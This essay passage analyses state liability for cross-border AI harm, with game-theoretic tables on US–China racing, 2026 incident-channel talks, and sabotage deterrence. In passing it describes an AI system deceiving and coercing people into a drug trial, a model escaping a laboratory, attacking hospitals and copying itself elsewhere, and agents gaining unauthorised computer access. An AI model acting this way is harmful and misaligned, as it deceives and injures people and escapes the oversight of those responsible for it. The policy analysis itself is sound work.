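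But the security would make the government less willing to join. Even if it exercised restraint, it would expect to pay $1.4 billion a year, and tying up $200 billion might cost it another $1 billion. It would join only if it thought exclusion at least 64% likely, compared with 40% if only certification were required. A coalition whose willingness to exclude countries is in doubt should therefore ask for little security at first and raise the amount once members depended on the market.

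If a home state refused to post anything, customers in the coalition could pay part of what they owe its developers into the account. Raising the money this way would take decades, as would collecting damages from AI companies' revenue.

Excluding a country would also harm the coalition. The coalition's companies might lose access to the best models while competitors elsewhere kept using them, and some members would use safety as an excuse to protect their own industries. An excluded power would have less reason to share warnings and more reason to build its own chips. Poor countries might fail inspections because they lack staff. The Tribune reports that FATF's assessments of the least developed countries found low effectiveness in 84% of the areas examined. Poor countries would need free inspections, and those without frontier developers would need an exemption from posting security.

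### How a coalition could start

Trager and colleagues recommend starting with a small group if a broad agreement takes too long. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of the civil aviation agency in about a month in 1944. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would be plausible founders, because together they buy a lot of AI and already have regulators or safety institutes.

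The founding countries could begin with a few standards that the 2026 incidents have made hard to oppose, such as isolating dangerous tests, keeping logs and telling foreign victims within 48 hours. Each founder would apply the standards at home and submit to an audit. They could then require a certificate for AI that governments buy or that runs essential services. Refusing a certificate for these uses would disrupt less trade than a general ban and would be easier to defend as a security measure.

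The United States could earn a provisional certificate if federal law, or binding agreements with its few frontier developers, met the standards. The founders would publish the audit and set a date for correcting any failures, as FATF does with its grey list. Asking a major power for security, or threatening its wider access to members' markets, would make sense only after members had carried out a smaller exclusion and kept to it under pressure.

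## Whether liability would change the race between the United States and China

The United States and China are the home states that matter most for frontier AI. In deciding how closely to supervise its laboratories, each has to consider what it would lose if it slowed them down and its rival kept going. That loss could outweigh liability for harm abroad that would otherwise have persuaded the government to act.

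### Two versions of the race

In the invented example, restraint costs a government $6 billion a year. It saves $2 billion in expected harm at home and up to $8 billion in payments abroad, depending on the collection rate. Now suppose two such governments can each either restrain their laboratories or race. A government gains $5 billion a year in trade and military power if it is ahead and loses the same amount if it is behind. If both race or both restrain, they stay level.

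In this race for the lead, a government that chooses restraint gives up $5 billion whatever its rival does. It loses a lead over a rival that restrains and falls behind a rival that races. Restraint would have to save $11 billion to be worthwhile, but it can save at most $10 billion. The table shows what a government gains each year, in billions of dollars, by restraining instead of racing:

| Collection rate | Rival restrains | Rival races |
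|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −9 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both governments race even if they expect to pay for all the harm they do abroad. Each would then be $4 billion a year better off if both held back, but could gain another $1 billion a year by secretly racing while the other holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Liability alone cannot solve it, but it would make an agreement easier to keep, because it cuts the reward for cheating from $9 billion a year to $1 billion.

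In the other version, a government fears falling behind but gains nothing from being ahead. It might worry that a rival with better models could break into its military networks, and be content as long as the two sides were level. In this race to keep up, restraint costs the extra $5 billion only if the rival races:

| Collection rate | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −9 |
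| 0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | +4 | −1 |

Once the collection rate reaches 0.5, a government has no reason to race if it expects its rival to hold back. If it expects its rival to race, it still races, even with full collection. The two countries could therefore settle into mutual restraint or mutual racing, and neither would want to change course alone.

A government needs less trust in its rival when the collection rate is higher. At a rate of 0.75, restraint is worthwhile if the government thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to show restraint too, and with full collection this threshold falls to 20%.

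The results also depend on valuing a lead at $5 billion. If a lead were worth less than $4 billion, full collection would make restraint worthwhile in both versions, whatever the rival did. If it were worth $50 billion, liability on this scale would hardly matter.

### Evidence about which race it is

The best evidence would be what a government does after its rival slows down. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, though no treaty required it. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later, which is how governments would behave in a race to keep up.

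The outcome was different for biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme. Some Soviet officials believed the American programme had also continued in secret, so they may have been trying to keep up rather than take the lead. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion from far away, but not the work inside a biological laboratory. AI falls in between, because satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

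If American developers publicly paused a type of training run for several months, chip orders and electricity use in China would be better evidence of the Chinese response than speeches. Faster Chinese work during the pause would suggest that China is racing to take the lead, while a matching pause would suggest that it is racing only to keep up, provided someone could verify both pauses.

The value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts. If a rival can match each new model within months, as DeepSeek nearly did in January 2025, being ahead may be worth little. If AI systems learn to build better AI systems without much human help, a short lead could grow until nobody can catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief gives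 China a reason to keep racing, but it does not show whether China would stop once it caught up.

If the American government offered to accept parity with China, that would be strong evidence that it was racing to keep up, because the offer would put the American lead at risk. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States give China equal access to the world's supply of chips if both countries ban recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The paper acknowledges that Chinese systems could then catch up or take the lead, but says a safety deal would probably require parity. A refusal to make the offer would be harder to interpret, because the government might want parity but doubt that it could detect cheating.

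### When nobody could collect

Both tables assume that claimants could still press the winner to pay. But a government might expect that winning would let it ignore a tribunal with little consequence, because it could defeat any other country's defences or would no longer need foreign trade. If it faces a collection rate of 0.8 but sees a 40% chance that the race will end this way, its effective rate is 0.48, just too low to make mutual restraint worthwhile in the race to keep up. The same expectation makes the lead more valuable, which is a further reason to race.

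Weil (2024) warns in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a catastrophe could also be so disruptive that the legal system stopped working, leaving no one to collect damages. He proposes penalising companies for near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a risky drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If a court found that using the system had also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer would owe another $2 billion, or $20 million to each victim. A similar penalty on states would be due while courts still worked and before either country had won the race.

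But near-miss penalties could encourage the wrong precautions. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, the host asked Weil whether developers might respond by keeping their best models for internal use. Weil accepted that this could reduce small accidents without reducing the largest risks, although he saw no strong reason to expect it. A government in a race would have an extra reason to favour such secrecy, because it would also hide the country's progress from its rival.

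### What the two governments have said and done

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly. Participants said the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

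The Trump administration was less interested at first. In its July 2025 plan, it criticised international bodies for "burdensome regulations" and called for countering Chinese influence in them. China replied by calling for more cooperation, which Martin and Kelly consider a reversal of the two countries' usual roles. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, alarmed both governments, and they began to discuss an emergency channel.

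In September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reports that American export controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks, and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

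At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) both mention the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

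On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Nobody can enforce it in court. In a due diligence case, the United States could present it as evidence of care, but a claimant could reply that the government had left safety to the companies' promises.

In November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover testing of advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in every major military operation,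 and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

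None of these statements shows which race the two countries are in. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, and two months later he announced joint ones. Bessent's warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins could reflect either a wish to dominate or a fear of falling behind.

### China's rules and both governments' views on liability

China's national rules for AI services mostly concern what the public sees. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output within legal limits. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The rules exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and this requirement might apply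 if a model escaped.

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked developers to keep AI under human control and make its behaviour traceable. In July 2025 it published an action plan on AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Neither the initiative nor the plan offers compensation to countries that suffer an accident.

The United States and China have both resisted broad liability for climate change, another kind of cross-border harm. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the United States insisted on a statement that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. In December 2024, at the hearings for the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, American and Chinese lawyers argued that the climate treaties should define states' duties and opposed wider responsibility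 under general international law. American diplomats have also told the UN that the International Law Commission's articles on prevention should remain non-binding.

These positions suggest that both governments would oppose an open-ended duty to pay for AI harm. A narrow treaty is still possible, since both countries belong to the Space Liability Convention.

### How the incident channel could affect claims

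The incident channel could become more useful to claimants than any of the leaders' statements. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a breach like the Medicare one had hit a Chinese portal, the United States would have had to report it under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's.

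Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Under such rules, a home state would lose one of its best defences in a due diligence case, which is that it did not know about the danger.

But the prospect of liability could deter either government from sending warnings through the channel, because a warning would be an admission. The two governments could agree that nobody may use a warning as evidence against the state that sent it. The claimant would then have to prove the same facts from logs and other records, but it would have received the warning in time to protect its systems.

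Negotiating liability would be much harder. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

### Whether only compliant states would carry the burden

Opponents of state liability can argue that it would restrain only governments that obey the law. The United States has ignored an international judgment and China has ignored an arbitral award, so neither always complies. But claimants might still find the United States easier to hold liable, because American journalists, courts and congressional committees can expose an accident even if the president would rather hide it. The Chinese government has more power to keep a developer's records secret.

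Suppose the countries are in the race to keep up, and the collection rate is 0.8 for the United States and 0.2 for China. China would lose $2.4 billion a year by holding back, even if the United States did the same, so it would race. The United States would then do better by racing too. Its expected payments abroad would be $12.8 billion a year, compared with $3.2 billion for China. The risk of a catastrophe would be no lower. Victims would have a better chance of compensation, but American officials would see the treaty as a tax on their country alone.

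A presumption against states that withhold logs could reduce this imbalance by making secrecy less useful to China. At a collection rate of 0.6, restraint would be worth $0.8 billion a year to China if the United States also restrained itself. The presumption would help only if China had accepted the tribunal and expected to pay at least part of any award against it.

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil answers the objection that liability would put companies at a disadvantage to foreign rivals by pointing out that foreign developers would also be liable if they harmed people in a country with strict liability laws. If the law depends on where the harm occurs, a Chinese company whose agent shut down a hospital in Ohio would face the same rule as OpenAI, so American developers would have no special disadvantage in the American market.

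Weil acknowledges that strict rules could push development elsewhere, and that the treaty he suggests for enforcing judgments against foreign developers may not be feasible between the United States and China. In the podcast interview, he said the two countries' laws are similar in structure, relying mainly on negligence and product liability, with strict liability in a few areas. Chinese courts tend to award less for pain and suffering, and fewer people sue in China because it is harder to find a lawyer who will take payment only if the case is won.

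He also told the podcast in July 2025 that the American lead was large enough to allow some caution, and that export controls would probably widen it. By September 2026, according to The Business Times, Chinese products were quickly narrowing the gap.

Weil's answer applies only partly to governments. A customary duty of due diligence binds both the United States and China, but a treaty on strict liability would bind only the states that joined. If only the United States joined, it would have to pay for an American accident in Kenya, while China could refuse to pay for a Chinese one.

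### What could work without full collection

Liability can make a difference even if claimants do not recover everything. At the earlier pessimistic collection rate of 0.21, a government in the race to keep up would lose about $2.3 billion a year if it and its rival both exercised restraint. Other pressures would have to be worth only that much to offset the loss, compared with $7.3 billion in the race for the lead.

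A treaty could avoid burdening one side alone by taking effect only after both countries had joined, and by letting either suspend it if the other refused to pay. Martin and Kelly suggest that an AI treaty could begin with just the leading states, as the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests did. But if a treaty requires particular countries to join, any one of them can keep it from taking effect. The comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

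Each country would also have reason to pay small claims to keep the right to bring its own. Suppose $200 billion of the harm from a Chinese catastrophe would fall on the United States, with the same 2% yearly probability as before. The right to claim from China would be worth up to $4 billion a year to the United States, or $40 billion over ten years. The American government might pay China an $8 billion penalty for a near miss to keep that right, but it would not pay $800 billion in compensation for a catastrophe to keep it. Reciprocity therefore gives countries more reason to pay near-miss penalties than to pay compensation for a catastrophe.

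Reputation and pressure from allies have affected a superpower race before. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability, a trivial sum for its nuclear programme. The accident also set off protests in Japan and elsewhere, which contributed to the test moratorium of 1958 and the partial test ban treaty of 1963. The treaty spared other people most of the fallout, but it allowed underground tests, and the arms race continued, with both superpowers carrying out more tests after the treaty than before it.

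Insurers could add to the pressure. Several of the largest reinsurers are European, and they could charge more to cover developers whose government rejected the treaty or did not inspect laboratories. If this cost a country's developers $1 billion a year, the collection rate at which restraint becomes worthwhile would fall by 12.5 percentage points. The effect would be small while developers can operate with little insurance, and China could have its state-owned insurers provide cover.

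Joining a liability treaty would also give a government reason to write clearer duties into its own law, as the space treaties did for private launches. Those duties could remain in force even if the government was no longer willing to pay for harm. An American president might withdraw from the treaty, but a licensing law would remain until Congress repealed it. China's leaders could change such a law more easily, but Chinese developers would have to follow it until then.

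Liability is most likely to change precautions that do not slow a country down. Suppose that isolating dangerous tests costs $1 billion a year, does not affect who leads, and cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 2% to 1.7%. This would prevent $3 billion of expected harm a year, including $0.6 billion at home. The precaution would pay for itself at a collection rate of about 0.17, below even the pessimistic estimate of 0.21, so both governments would adopt it in either version of the race. Liability could therefore make the race less dangerous for other countries even if neither country stopped racing.

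### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a way to discourage racing without courts. If one state tries to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because each could disrupt the others' projects.

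The threat escalates in steps. A state first spies on its rival's laboratories to learn what they are building. If it sees a dangerous project, it can covertly corrupt the training run, for instance through a recruited employee. It can then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling. As a last resort, it can bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that a limited attack does not start a larger war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

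Sabotage could deter a government that liability would not. A state that expects to become too powerful to be forced to pay damages still has to reach that position, and a rival can attack before it does. A rival can also attack a project that might kill everyone before the harm occurs. In the race for the lead, with a collection rate of 0.21, a 15% yearly chance of losing a $50 billion data centre would be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

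Sabotaging an AI project is much riskier than bringing a lawsuit. A nuclear power can see missiles coming, but a state that sabotages an AI project has to guess what the project would become. If an attack carried even a 1% chance of starting a war that cost $10 trillion, its expected cost would be $100 billion. In the example, restraint prevents only $10 billion of expected harm a year, so the attack would make sense only against a far larger danger. A false accusation in a liability case would waste the tribunal's time and could sour relations, but the accused state could answer it with evidence.

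Fear of sabotage could also make accidents more likely. A government might disperse its data centres, hide its projects and rush to finish before a rival could strike, which would make the work harder to inspect. If a model then escaped, the home state could blame a foreign saboteur. A liability treaty would need to settle in advance whether the state still had to pay.

Most acts of sabotage would also be unlawful. Destroying equipment in another country without its consent normally violates its sovereignty, and bombing a data centre is a use of force. A state could not justify the bombing as a countermeasure, and it could justify a cyberattack as one only if the targeted state had breached international law. Building a powerful model is not in itself a breach.

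### Acting against an unwilling or unable state

Some governments claim a right to use force inside a country that cannot or will not stop an armed group from attacking others. In September 2014 the United States told the UN that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop the Islamic State from using its territory, and bombed the group there without Syria's consent. Britain, Turkey, Australia and Canada made similar arguments. Many other governments reject the doctrine or have not endorsed it, and China has argued that the state where the force is used must consent.

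A state could try to extend this doctrine to AI. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American hospitals from servers in China, and Beijing could not stop it, Washington might claim a right to destroy the servers. The American case would be weak if nobody had directed the model, because self-defence requires an armed attack and the doctrine concerns organised groups that attack deliberately. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected an American plea of self-defence against Iran, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran had aimed some of the attacks at American ships. In a case brought by Congo, the court also rejected Uganda's plea of self-defence because it could not attribute the rebels' attacks to Congo. It left open whether a state may respond with force to large-scale attacks by an independent group.

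The doctrine is also dangerous between nuclear powers, because China, unlike Syria, could retaliate against the United States. The two governments might disagree about whether China was unable to stop the model, was still trying to stop it, or had sent it. An attack on the servers could destroy the logs needed to settle this, along with the evidence for a later compensation claim. The attack might also fail to stop the model if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

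The plea of necessity would be a safer basis for a limited cyber operation. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if the breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The International Law Commission cites Britain's 1967 bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker leaking oil off the English coast. The ship lay outside British waters, but no government protested.

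Disabling a few rented servers in China might meet this test if those servers were shutting down American hospitals and Chinese officials did not respond, but cutting the power to a Chinese city would not. The United States could plead necessity without showing that China did anything wrong, though it might still have to compensate the owners of the servers.

A treaty could reduce the need for any such operation by requiring each state to shut down a dangerous model within hours of a request through the incident channel. The United States and China probably wouldn't let each other's officials into their networks, but they might accept a duty to act on requests themselves and preserve the logs, and to pay more compensation for any harm that followed an unjustified refusal.
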